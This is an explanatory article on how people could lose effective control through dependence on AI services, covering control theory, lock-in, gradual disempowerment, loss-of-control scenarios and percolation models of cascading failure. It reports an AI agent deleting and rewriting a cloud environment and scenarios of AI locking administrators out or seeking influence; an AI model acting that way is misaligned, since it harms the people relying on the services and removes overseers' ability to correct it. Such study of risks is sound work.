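# Human disempowerment through severed dependencies, without an AI takeover

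## What it means to lose control through dependence

Human disempowerment is people's loss of effective control over outcomes that matter to them. Most writing on how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause it describes an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control against human wishes through force, deception or strategy. People could also lose control without such an attack. Hospitals, food supply, payments and government offices may come to run through AI systems that nobody can replace, work around or safely switch off. People might then keep all their current offices and legal rights but still be unable to get things done. Whether this could happen is disputed, and it is even harder to determine whether the loss of control would last. A month without payments or power would be a disaster, but the loss would not be permanent if society recovered.

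A hypothetical regional hospital uses three AI services that run in one supplier's data centre. One draws up the staff rota, another forecasts demand and orders drugs and blood, and the third handles triage, the ranking of arriving patients by urgency. The wards have a dependency on the supplier because they cannot function unless its services do. If a service stops, no longer responds, or is withdrawn by the supplier, the hospital has a severed dependency. Without a rota, the operating theatres close, ambulances divert to the next town, and the hospital there fills up. This is a cascade, a chain in which one failure causes further failures in whatever depended on it. How far a cascade spreads depends partly on coupling, the share of parts in one network that cannot work without a particular part of another. If 30 of the hospital's 40 departments need the data centre, the coupling is 0.75.

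A fallback might keep the hospital open, if it includes paper triage forms, a telephone list of nurses, a reserve of blood, and staff who have practised working this way. A binder that nobody has opened since the software arrived does not count as a fallback. The last term is the decision channel, the route that carries information to a decision-maker and instructions to the people who carry them out. The hospital's director reads waiting times from the triage software and moves nurses using the rota software, so both information and instructions pass through the supplier.

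### Effective control and formal authority

The director has formal authority, the legal right to decide how the hospital runs. Effective control is the practical ability to set a goal, get it carried out, and change or stop the work along the way. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) calls this ability "control" and defines it as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, when the outcome is not a foregone conclusion. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and someone who plays the lottery without cheating doesn't control whether they win, because they can't win reliably.

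On this account, a person, firm or society needs four things to be in control. First, it must be able to set goals, and to drop or replace them when they fail. Second, it needs a working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Third, it needs what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, a range of responses wide enough for the range of problems it faces. A heating system that can handle an ordinary winter but not a blizzard lacks requisite variety. Fourth, its parts must pursue goals compatible with those of the whole. A failure in any of these reduces control but seldom eliminates it.

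Chin and colleagues also write the idea as a function. Let *g* be a goal and *s* a system for reaching it, where "system" covers staff and habits as well as software. Then *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes if the goal is plausible and the system has a high chance of attaining it, and an entity controls *g* if *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes for some *s* available to it. Suppose a hospital's goal is to treat the most urgent patients first, and *f* = yes for nurses with a paper protocol. The hospital then adopts AI software for which *f* = yes too, perhaps with better results, so its control has if anything grown. But once the nurses who know the protocol retire and nobody trains others, every available *s* for which *f* = yes contains the software. The wards look the same, but the hospital has lost its fallback, which in this notation is an *s* with no AI service in it.

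People can keep their formal authority even as they lose control through dependence. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler it called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many Koreans read as mockery of the country's democracy movement. As Chin and colleagues recount, the company's internal investigation traced the slogan to a generative AI tool that staff had allegedly asked for a rhyme. Seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval, and each stage existed so that a person could say no. Some signed without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without sending it to superiors for approval. The approvers kept their right to decide, and most of the fault lies with a slack procedure, but that right no longer had much influence on what the company did.

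Dependence need not reduce control, and through most of the history of technology it has probably increased it. Chin and colleagues observe that few people can still light a fire by rubbing sticks together, yet matches have made people better at lighting fires. Losing a skill is harmless when the substitute is easy to replace, as matches are, because many companies make them and people can keep them at home. The argument over AI is largely about whether it will be as easy to replace. A hospital that rents an AI triage service by the month depends on a company that can fail or change its terms. There are also few suppliers. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate from late 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of the market in which businesses connect their own software to large language models.

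### Two directions of dependence

The hospital example shows people depending on systems, but institutions also depend on people. A hospital needs nurses, a treasury needs taxpayers, and a government needs officials who carry out its orders and a public that consents to them. Because of that need, people with no authority can still influence institutions by striking, refusing to pay taxes, or voting the government out. Chin and colleagues describe voting as a limit on what a government can do while staying in office, which keeps its goals close to the public's. They add that rulers can also restrict the public, and that AI may help rulers more than it helps the public.

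People can lose control when they are cut off from a system they depend on, or when an institution stops depending on them. In the first case, they lose the means to act and notice within hours. An engineer can restart a data centre, and a hospital that relies on it can recover by evening. In the second case, people lose leverage while everything keeps working. If nurses strike, for example, the wards run without them, so the strike puts no pressure on the hospital. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) use the term "gradual disempowerment" for this erosion of human influence as AI replaces the work and participation on which institutions depended. No comparable repair restores people's leverage, because the institution that would have to restore it no longer has a reason to. The second loss can also worsen the first, since workers without bargaining power are badly placed to insist on the paper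 forms and regular drills that would help them cope with an outage.

### Interruption, lock-in and intermediation

When people depend on a system, they can lose control because it stops, because they cannot stop it, or because they see and act only through it.

Interruption is the simplest of these. In December 2025 an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote an entire software environment at Amazon Web Services, the cloud-computing business that many other companies rely on. Chin and colleagues report that this caused a regional outage of more than 13 hours and took down services that depended on the environment. They treat such events as a threat to goal-setting as well as to daily work, because a board or a cabinet whose communications are down cannot meet to decide anything. But the outage was temporary, and even an interruption that does enormous damage can leave everyone in charge of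 the same things a week later, unless something prevents the systems from being restarted.

With lock-in, the service keeps running, and those entitled to stop it will not, because stopping costs so much. For example, an organisation buys an expensive AI system to pursue certain goals, later wants different ones, and finds that changing or replacing the system would cost too much. Chin and colleagues also mention the harder case in which switching off is practically impossible, because the system operates somewhere out of reach or on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly with no single owner. When the only obstacle is cost, the organisation can still have a real choice. A hospital may sensibly keep a mediocre triage system because a replacement would take two years' budget. As the cost rises, the choice becomes nominal. Lock-in has no sharp threshold, so people can disagree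 in good faith about whether a given organisation has reached it.

Intermediation leaves people free to act but controls what they see and where their orders go. When the director asks whether triage is working well, the answer comes from the triage supplier's own dashboard. Chin and colleagues extend the point to whole societies. Shared goals used to form through conversation, the press, trade and the slow vetting of institutions, and AI systems that select or generate content now mediate those channels. They cite a 2023 field experiment by Gauthier and colleagues on roughly 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on the platform's algorithmic feed moved users' political attitudes towards more conservative positions, and the shift persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. A channel can therefore change what people want as well as what they know, which makes the loss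 of control hard for them to detect. The experiment is weaker as evidence of lost control, because intermediation removes control only where nobody can check the channel or go round it, and these users could switch feeds or read a newspaper.

### Temporary and permanent loss

Official definitions of "loss of control" differ on whether the loss has to last. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares several of them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this includes any case in which a coding assistant wipes a database against instructions. Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, there must also be "no clear path to regaining control".

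Stix and colleagues grade events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They searched 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and judged only 12 concrete enough to estimate the damage in money. They call an event a Deviation if it is easy to contain and causes less than about $1.4 billion in damage, a threshold they adapted from a United States homeland-security assessment. None of the 12 was that small. Eight were cases of Bounded loss of control, where the damage is great and containment is costly but possible. In one of these, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow drastically, and people eventually pull the systems offline. The other four were cases of Strict loss of control, which is maximal and permanent, and all four ended in human extinction.

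Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for severity and persistence, so their graph cannot show a permanent loss with a low economic cost. They also excluded human disempowerment because of its uncertain nature. For dependence, the outcome that matters most is a population that is alive and fed but permanently unable to change how its affairs are run, and this has no obvious place on the graph.

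Both official definitions concern control of an AI model. Chin and colleagues ask instead whether people keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable supply of food. They argue that humans can lose this control without any AI gaining it, which distinguishes this kind of loss from a takeover. Stix and colleagues make a partly similar argument: even if every AI system pursued the goals its makers intended, malfunctions could still trigger a loss of control once society had given AI systems enough access and resources. Disempowerment also differs from an ordinary outage, which people can end with tools and knowledge that the outage has not affected, and from extinction, which leaves nobody to be disempowered.

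Permanence also depends on whose control is at stake, and over what. Chin and colleagues illustrate this with the *Titanic*, which could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments. The iceberg ruptured five, and there were too few lifeboats. Some passengers lost their belongings and arrived late but still reached America alive, while most of those aboard died. Similarly, a 13-hour outage at the imaginary hospital causes a temporary loss of control for the hospital but a permanent one for a patient who dies during it.

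A society would lose control permanently only if it had no realistic way of regaining it, so a long stoppage alone would not be enough. People might be unable to rebuild what failed, perhaps because everyone with the skills had died or because the repair required the system that had stopped. Or they might have the means but lack the power to use them, because those who benefit from the present arrangement no longer need anyone else's cooperation. Chin and colleagues borrow a distinction from the mathematics of stability between disturbances that die away and disturbances that grow. They conclude that systems should be designed to absorb partial failures, since preventing every failure is impossible. They describe what to look for but do not estimate how close any real society is to a failure that would grow.

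### Early versions of the idea

The worry that people could lose control by depending on machines is older than computers. In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler under the name Cellarius. Butler noted that people and machines depended on each other, and that machines needed human hands even to reproduce. The letter called, at least partly in jest, for the destruction of every machine. Butler wrote that if readers thought this impossible, it proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". This is the earliest and crudest form of the lock-in argument. But being unable to give up machines does not prove servitude, because people could not give up farming either, and few would call that servitude.

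Butler returned to the subject in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, where a fictional author argues that people left with neither machines nor the knowledge to make new ones would be "extinct in six weeks". The author therefore rules out destroying all machines and proposes scrapping as many as people can spare. But according to the same pages, anyone who fails to adopt the best machines falls behind competitors who do, so nobody will scrap them. The chapter *The Book of the Machines* also urges readers to hold back the advance of machines "while we can still check it".

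E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* appeared in *The Oxford and Cambridge Review* in November 1909 (*Wired*, *Nov. 1, 1909*). Its characters live underground in single rooms, and a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food and conversation. The Machine has no hostile intentions. The authorities abolish the respirators that let people visit the surface, and hardly anyone minds. Each year workers know their own duties better and their neighbours' less, until nobody understands the whole Machine. The Committee of the Mending Apparatus handles complaints about faults, including complaints about itself. People complain of mouldy artificial fruit and stinking bathwater, then grow used to them. Then the Committee admits that the Mending Apparatus needs mending, and some time later the whole Machine stops. A cell door still opens, because it works on a simple hinge with no connection to the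 power station. The city's inhabitants die, but people they had abandoned survive on the surface. The story is fiction, not evidence, but it illustrates interruption, intermediation, a discarded fallback and a repair system that fails along with what it repairs. The loss is permanent for the city but not for humanity.

In "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", a 1960 article in *Science*, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued that a machine may remain open to human criticism in theory but act so fast that the criticism comes too late to matter. People can then have full authority over the machine and still be unable to stop it in time, like a driver who brakes too close to a wall.

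In the first half of the 2019 essay "What failure looks like", Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described societies using AI to pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as reported crime or company profits, while human reasoning gradually loses its power to correct their course. The second half is closer to a takeover, because some AI systems come to seek influence for its own sake, but its claim about dependence does not need that assumption. Christiano argued that as automated systems take over more of the work, society eventually reaches a point at which it could not recover if many of them failed together, and that a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster might then be enough to trigger those failures.

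## The argument that dependence alone could remove human control

Christiano's warning that a society might become unable to recover from a joint failure of its automated systems depends on several steps, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others. Set out as premises, the argument is:

1. Delegation is locally rational. Each organisation does better, given what its competitors are doing, by handing more of its work and decisions to AI.
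2. The alternatives then lapse. Staff who did the work leave or forget how, older suppliers close, and nobody pays to maintain a procedure that nobody uses.
3. Stopping becomes too costly, or the service fails. Either people cannot afford to switch the systems off, or the systems stop and essential functions stop with them.
4. No realistic route back remains. People can neither rebuild what they had nor build something else that they would control.

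If all four premises hold for a whole society, its people have permanently lost effective control, even though no AI system tried to take it.

The claims that delegation is rational and that alternatives lapse are empirical. Researchers can count the organisations that use AI, and they can remove the software and see whether people can still do the task. The claim about stopping is also empirical for a single hospital, which can find out what a replacement would cost, but applying it to a whole country is extrapolation. The claim that no route back would remain is conjecture, because no society has depended on AI this heavily, tried to stop and failed.

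The argument also has to hold for whole societies, not just single organisations. A hospital whose staff no longer know how to run triage on paper can hire nurses who do from another hospital, so a society loses such alternatives only if they lapse almost everywhere.

### Delegation and the loss of alternatives

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is mostly about deterrence between states that compete over AI, but a short passage describes how firms could lose control through ordinary competition. A firm first uses AI for emails and administration, then for whole departments, and finally for supply chains too large for any person to follow. Managers who insist on understanding every decision fall behind competitors who do not. Once AI-run operations set the pace, the firm needs more AI to keep up, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "self-reinforcing dependence".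 No one ever decides to give up authority, since each step only saves some time or money.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, class this kind of scenario as an indirect risk of AI. They distinguish harm caused by an AI system's own decisions, harm caused by a malicious person using AI, and harm that arises from interactions among people, institutions and software. The third kind can occur even when everyone means well and every component works as designed. Competition can cause it when firms or states that all value safety still deploy too early because each fears that the others will. But they add that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change the incentives. For example, a hospital that expects to pay damages for triage errors has a reason to keep nurses who can check the software.

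There is good reason to think delegation is under way. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) concludes that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. This supports the first premise, but it does not show that operators have lost their older ways of working.

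Researchers disagree about how quickly people will delegate to AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, regard AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended work, and report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. If they are right, people have longer to notice what they are losing, but they could still lose control slowly. Some of the bottlenecks are also points where a person has to approve something. Kapoor and colleagues do not want to preserve bottlenecks for their own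 sake, and they ask whether drug testing could be made faster. Whether such reforms weaken human control depends on whether the approvals they remove had given people any real influence over the outcome.

Human alternatives to AI can lapse even before AI is good enough to replace them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use the term "anticipatory disinvestment" for what happens when people and employers stop investing in human skills because they expect AI to make those skills worthless. Suppose medical students choose other specialties because they expect software to read X-rays within ten years. Hospitals then run short of radiologists and buy the software sooner, perhaps before it is ready. The students' expectation thus helps make hospitals dependent on the software. Experiments have begun to test whether people can regain a lapsed skill.

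Markets offer good protection against the failure of a single AI supplier. Rivals will want its customers, and a hospital can also run a model with openly available weights on its own machines, which no supplier can withdraw. These substitutes protect less well when they share a weakness. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a cascade from a common-mode failure, in which several services fail together because they have the same weakness. Suppose a hospital uses two triage suppliers, each of which fails in 1% of weeks. If the hospital assumes the failures are independent, it will expect both to be down in one week out of 10,000, or about once in 190 years. But if half of each supplier's failures come from a data centre that both use, both will be down in at least one week out of 200, or about once in four years.

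Markets also give organisations little reason to maintain a way to work without AI, which is the substitute that matters most here. Paper forms and practised staff cost money every year and bring in none until something breaks, so a hospital that keeps them looks less efficient than one that doesn't. Regulators and insurers can correct this by requiring such backups, as they do with fire doors. The objection therefore shows that dependence on AI in general need not mean dependence on any particular company, but not that competition would preserve human skills.

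### Systems too costly to switch off

Hendrycks and colleagues call the later stage "irreversible entanglement". Infrastructure and markets come to rely on AI so heavily that removing it would risk collapse, and people lose the skills they would need to take over again. They compare this to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. Governments face a similar problem, because a military that gave up automated defences would be outmatched by one that kept them. In their account, small and apparently sensible decisions accumulate until AI systems have effective control.

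The usual reply to such worries is that people can always turn a computer off, and Sienicki and Sienicki agree that in many settings this is a practical safeguard. It works if people notice the danger in time, can reach the components that cause it, and can stop them without creating a greater hazard. Dependence undermines the third condition. An organisation can have the legal right to stop a system, and physical access to it, but still lack effective control because it has no other way to provide the service, which makes stopping very hard.

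They list six things that the capacity to intervene depends on: whether people can locate the harmful process, observe what it does, find someone with authority to act, and isolate the relevant parts; how much depends on the system; and whether an independent fallback exists. They write this as a function of six variables but give no formula, because they intend it as a checklist rather than a measurement. The imaginary hospital shows why an off switch is of little use without a fallback. The director can cancel the contract, and a technician can block the connection to the supplier in a minute. But 30 of the 40 departments then have no rota, and the hospital has thrown out its paper forms.

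The comparison with the power grid can also be used against the argument. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, classifies electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies despite their transformative effects, and proposes seeing AI the same way. Societies cannot do without electricity, but they still control the grid because they can change it a piece at a time. A regulator caps prices, a town replaces a coal plant, and engineers disconnect one district to save the rest. This defeats the simplest version of the argument, in which people lose control of a system as soon as shutting it down would be too damaging. Dependence removes control only if people also lose the ability to change the system while it runs.

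AI may still differ from electricity in relevant ways. Triage software helps decide which patient a hospital treats first, whereas a power grid only supplies the hospital with electricity. The software may also produce the figures the director would use to judge its decisions, so people who want to change it may not know what needs changing. Employers and governments also still needed people after electricity arrived. Electric machines needed operators, and the operators could strike. An AI system that could do nearly all human work would remove that need, so experience with electricity is a poor guide to what would happen next.

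Another objection is that dependence on a tool gives power to its owners, not to the tool. When a hospital cannot do without triage software, the supplier can raise its prices or dictate terms, but the software gains nothing. This seems right for the near future, and it weakens the conclusion of Hendrycks and colleagues that control would pass to AI. The distinction matters in practice because a company that holds power can be sued, taxed, regulated or nationalised. Sienicki and Sienicki accordingly treat the concentration of power as a separate pathway, which can occur even when the technology behaves exactly as its operators intend.

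But the hospital's loss is the same whoever gains by it, and if a few owners decide everything, nearly everyone in the society is disempowered. The owners may not keep control either. An owner who loses money by overriding the software is under the same pressure as any other manager, and may end up approving whatever it recommends. Shareholders of large companies are already in a somewhat similar position, since they own the firm but mostly vote as its managers suggest, though they can dismiss those managers and sometimes do. So the claim that even the owners would lose control needs evidence beyond everyone else's dependence on them.

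### Why the economy, culture and states serve people

Kulveit and colleagues ask why large institutions serve human interests at all, given that nobody designed the economy or the state to do so reliably. People have some explicit control, such as voting and consumer choice. The rest of their influence comes from institutions needing their work, which also obliges institutions to keep people alive, reasonably healthy and willing to cooperate. This second influence is easy to overlook because it has always been present. If AI takes over the work, it weakens. Explicit control weakens too, since a vote or a purchase matters less when the institution can manage without the person behind it.

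Firms produce what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get their money by working. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers could move to others. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could be different because it might compete with people across almost all cognitive work. If it did, wages would make up a smaller share of income, and firms would produce more for the owners of AI systems or for other firms. An economy could then grow quickly while producing less and less for ordinary households. People might still become richer in absolute terms while their share of resources shrank, and with it their influence over what firms produce. In a worse version, which Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, people could no longer secure what they need to live.

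This depends on how completely AI replaces human work. If some necessary work cannot be automated, the people who do it could become better paid and more influential. People without wages would also still have money to spend if they owned shares in AI companies or received a dividend from taxes on those companies. But they could no longer defend that income by striking, and would depend on the government to keep paying it.

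The argument about culture is that beliefs and customs have so far depended on people to hold and spread them. A belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out with its followers or lose ground to those of more successful neighbours. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an otherwise critical essay, calls this a great point, because cultural evolution has had to keep people economically productive and therefore alive. AI systems that write, recommend and converse could weaken this constraint. Ideas could spread because they hold attention or suit the systems that transmit them, even if they left people worse off, and if nobody needed a population's work, adopting such ideas would do it no immediate economic harm. This is the hardest of the three arguments to test. Harmful customs have persisted for centuries without AI, so the constraint was already loose, and nobody has measured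 how much protection it gave.

According to the argument about states, a government that taxes its citizens has an interest in their prosperity, and one that relies on soldiers must consider which orders they will obey. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on AI revenue to a rentier state, which gets more of its income from oil or minerals than from taxing its people. Rentier states depend less on their citizens' productivity or consent, and many have been unresponsive to them. If AI also did the work of clerks, police and soldiers, citizens would lose the protection of officials who refuse orders.

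The comparison with rentier states supports the mechanism but doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable. Norway has remained a democracy despite large oil revenues, most likely because its democratic institutions were strong before the oil arrived. This suggests that a country whose courts, parliament and press already work well might keep them after its government stops needing the public's labour. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff the ministries and the army, and no existing rentier state shows what happens when that need disappears too.

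### Losses that weaken the means of repair

People often use one institution to correct another. If companies mistreat their customers, voters ask the government to regulate them. If the government is corrupt, newspapers expose it, and businesses and unions can withhold their cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this protection fails when people lose influence over all of these institutions at once. Economic power shapes political decisions and cultural narratives, and cultural change affects how people vote and spend.

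Suppose that a few AI companies provide most of a country's tax revenue. Voters might want to restrict them, but the finance ministry cannot afford to lose the revenue. The voters might campaign instead, but they would have to reach people through feeds and assistants that the same companies run. They might refuse to work, but the companies employ hardly anyone. Each of these remedies could have made up for the loss of another, but all of them depended on people being needed.

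Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes a more general argument about harms that interact. He argues that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as disinformation, large accidents and greater concentration of wealth, and that together they will do much more damage than the sum of what each would have done alone. He also argues that the total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Bales assumes a world in which no single actor dominates, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent pursues its goals without limit, which excludes a takeover of the familiar kind.

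One of the harms, accidental damage, bears directly on dependence. An AI system can make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces and still cause more accidental damage if interconnected services rely on it and its rare mistakes bring them all down. Nurses make small errors on different days, for example, while a triage model shared by every hospital may make the same error in all of them on one afternoon. Bales aims only to show that the scenario is plausible enough to deserve attention, much as NASA studies how a mission might fail without predicting that it will. He deliberately focuses on what could go wrong and says little about benefits such as better cyber defence, so readers cannot use the paper to judge how likely the outcome is.

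A 2025 essay, "Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe", describes how such an interaction could escalate. In a disempowerment spiral, a threat damages a system's capacity to respond to it, and the weaker response lets the threat grow. The essay's example is a city that falls under the control of organised crime. The gang frightens witnesses and bribes officers, so fewer crimes lead to convictions. It then has more money and a more fearsome reputation, which it uses to bribe and frighten more people, and it never has to defeat the police in a battle. An outage can follow the same pattern without anyone intending it. In an example from Sienicki and Sienicki, a communications failure hampers emergency coordination, which delays repairs and prolongs the failure.

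People can stop a spiral if they still have some capacity to respond that the threat has not yet reached. A city can bring in outside police whom the gang has not bribed, and engineers can use radio to coordinate repairs to a telephone network. Most real crises end because plenty of this capacity remains.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a sociologically minded critique, Jedlička (2026) objects mainly that Kulveit and colleagues use only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss leads to more, and leave out feedback that would slow the process down. In their account, people slide towards catastrophe without much opposition, but history suggests that they would resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America bargained over the use of AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens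 are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were.

This is a serious gap in the theory, but the precedents are mixed. The textile workers failed to stop the machines. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed their scripts, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with what happens once institutions no longer need people's work. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while institutions still depend on people. Jedlička also describes how workers, service firms and infrastructure providers whose livelihoods come from the AI industry could form a political bloc to defend it, which would help to entrench AI. The public may then divide over AI, with some people's jobs depending on the systems that others want to restrict.

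*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people could lose power without any AI system seeking it, but argues that this would still require misaligned AI, meaning systems that do not reliably serve the people they are supposed to serve. It also argues that losing power this way is much less worrying than AI that seeks power. If everyone had an AI adviser that faithfully pursued their interests, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise while they still had some. But a loyal adviser to a firm may correctly tell it to automate before its rivals do. Even if every AI obeyed its user perfectly, users would still face a collective-action problem, though their AIs might make an agreement to limit automation easier to negotiate and enforce.

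### From disruption to permanence

Even if everything so far is true, the loss of control could still be temporary. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that permanence needs a separate argument. Mathematical models of linked networks show, under stated assumptions, that a failure can spread, but that is a much weaker result than showing that humanity could never recover from it. Even after 20 years without recovery, calling the loss irreversible requires explaining what would keep preventing recovery.

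They make the separation explicit with a probability identity. Let *C* be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and let *E* be a permanent endpoint: human extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Let *Q* be the probability of avoiding every such endpoint if the catastrophe happens. Then

*P*(*E*) = *P*(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + *P*(*E* without *C*).

The original argument includes no numbers, so the ones here are invented to illustrate it. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, and society would avoid a permanent endpoint in 98% of those cases (*Q*). Catastrophe then contributes 0.2 percentage points of permanent risk. If the chance of a permanent loss without any catastrophe is 1%, the total risk is 1.2%, most of it from gradual change without a breakdown. Better emergency planning would raise *Q* but barely reduce that larger part of the risk.

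Sienicki and Sienicki propose a notional scale of human agency from 0, where people have no meaningful influence, to 1, where their influence is strong. A low score at one moment is weak evidence that the condition will last. A country under military occupation might score close to 0 and govern itself again five years later.

If AI services failed, it is hard to see why people could never recover. They live in many places and rely on infrastructure to different degrees. Books survive power cuts, and a new generation can learn to run a hospital or a railway even if everyone who used to do it has died. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society can keep its equipment and experts but lose the ability to bring them together where they are needed, which could make a disaster far worse. But coordination can restart locally and spread, as it has after wars. For the interruption to become permanent,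 something else would have to keep undoing the repairs, or so many people would have to die that too few were left to rebuild. Dependence on AI could contribute to such a disaster, but it does not explain on its own why nobody would recover.

It is easier to explain why the loss of control would be permanent if the AI systems keep running, because institutions that no longer need people have little reason to give them back their leverage. Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss in this version as effectively irreversible. But AI would first have to replace human work almost completely, including repairs, policing and the manufacture of its own hardware. People keep some leverage as long as they are still needed for any of that work.

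The most common reply is that institutions will adapt before dependence removes human control. Sienicki and Sienicki take it seriously, because aviation, medicine, finance and nuclear power all acquired standards and regulators as their hazards became clear. Past adaptation shows that institutions can improve, but not that they will do so in time. They can get better every year and still fall further behind if the systems they oversee change faster.

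Kapoor and colleagues are more hopeful. They describe institutions as an important source of stability that also needs serious reform, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from shocks, the most neglected defence against AI risk. They recommend alignment as only one part of a portfolio of defences, which fits the dependence argument because even perfectly aligned triage software can go offline. Resilience addresses the worry about interruption better than the worry about leverage, because a government that no longer needs its citizens may also see little reason to make them resilient.

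The remedies that Kulveit and colleagues propose have the same difficulty, because they all need a government that still responds to the public. They include tracking how much influence people retain over the economy, culture and government, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. These remedies are realistic early on but become less so over time, so the timing of reform matters more than its exact content.

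Jedlička criticises the assumption that AI would be rolled out uniformly and end in global disempowerment, and expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt it at different speeds and under different rules. A country that kept its skills and its responsive institutions could train other countries' engineers and show their citizens that another arrangement works. That would give other countries a realistic way to regain control. Hendrycks and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, arguing that a state that holds back is outmatched militarily and a firm that holds back loses its customers. Whether the loss of control could be permanent therefore depends heavily on how much of a disadvantage it is for a country to keep people able to do the work, and whether the country can stay independent despite that disadvantage.

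## Mathematical models of failures that spread between dependent networks

The argument from dependence holds only if a failure in one place can bring down services elsewhere, and mathematical models can show when that would happen in a simplified system. For more than fifteen years, physicists have studied pairs of networks in which the parts of one need the parts of the other. They found that two such networks can survive much less damage than either could alone, and that they tend to collapse suddenly rather than gradually. These results follow from the models' assumptions, so the dispute is over whether hospitals, power companies and AI services fit them.

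### Percolation in a single network

A network consists of nodes joined by links. A node might be a hospital, and a link might mean that two hospitals send each other patients and supplies. Percolation theory is the study of how a network breaks up as it loses nodes. Researchers delete nodes at random, along with their links, and measure the largest group of remaining nodes that still connect to one another, which they call the giant component. Only nodes in the giant component count as working, so an undamaged node counts as failed if it is cut off from that group.

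The simplest case is an Erdős–Rényi network, in which links join pairs of nodes at random. Let *k* be the mean number of links per node, *p* the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, and *P* the share of all nodes that end up in the giant component. A node belongs to the giant component if it survives the damage, which has probability *p*, and if at least one of its neighbours belongs to the component too. On average it has *kP* such neighbours, and in a random network the chance of having none is e^(−*kP*). So

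*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*)).

*P* = 0 is always a solution, and it means that no giant component exists. A positive solution exists only if *pk* is greater than 1, meaning that a node has more than one surviving neighbour on average. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010), a review, explains that the threshold is therefore *p* = 1/*k*. With *k* = 4 the threshold is 0.25, so the network has a giant component until it loses 75% of its nodes. The giant component shrinks gradually, to about 9% of the original nodes when 70% are gone and about 2% when 74% are gone.

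### Two networks that need each other

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, added a second network. In their model, every node in network A has one partner in network B, and neither partner can work without the other. Their example is a set of power stations and the computers that control them, and Havlin and colleagues illustrate it with a map of the Italian grid, which failed across the country in 2003. The model has two kinds of link. Connectivity links join nodes within a network, and dependency links join partners in different networks. A cascade then runs as follows:

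1. Delete a random share 1 − *p* of the nodes in A, together with their partners in B.
2. Find the giant component of A. The nodes outside it fail, and so do their partners in B.
3. Find the giant component of what remains of B. The nodes outside it fail, and so do their partners in A.
4. Repeat until no more nodes fail.

The two networks have different connectivity links, so a node with many neighbours in A may have a partner with few in B. Each round can therefore isolate nodes that were still connected after the previous one.

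A node now needs a working neighbour in both networks. The chance of having one is 1 − e^(−*kP*) in each, so for two fully dependent networks with the same mean degree

*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))².

The square makes the collapse sudden. When *P* is small, the expression in brackets is close to *kP*, so the right-hand side is close to *pk*²*P*², which is far smaller than *P*. A very small core therefore cannot sustain itself, and *P* cannot approach zero gradually. Buldyrev and colleagues found that the positive solution disappears at *p* = 2.4554/*k*, when the core still contains 1.2564/*k* of the nodes. For *k* = 4, these values are about 0.61 and 0.31. About 31% of the nodes keep working if the initial damage removes slightly less than 39% of them, but none do if it removes slightly more. Dependence reduces the loss that the system can tolerate from 75% to about 39%.

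Solving the two equations for *k* = 4 gives these shares of nodes still working:

| Nodes removed at the start | One network alone | Two fully dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
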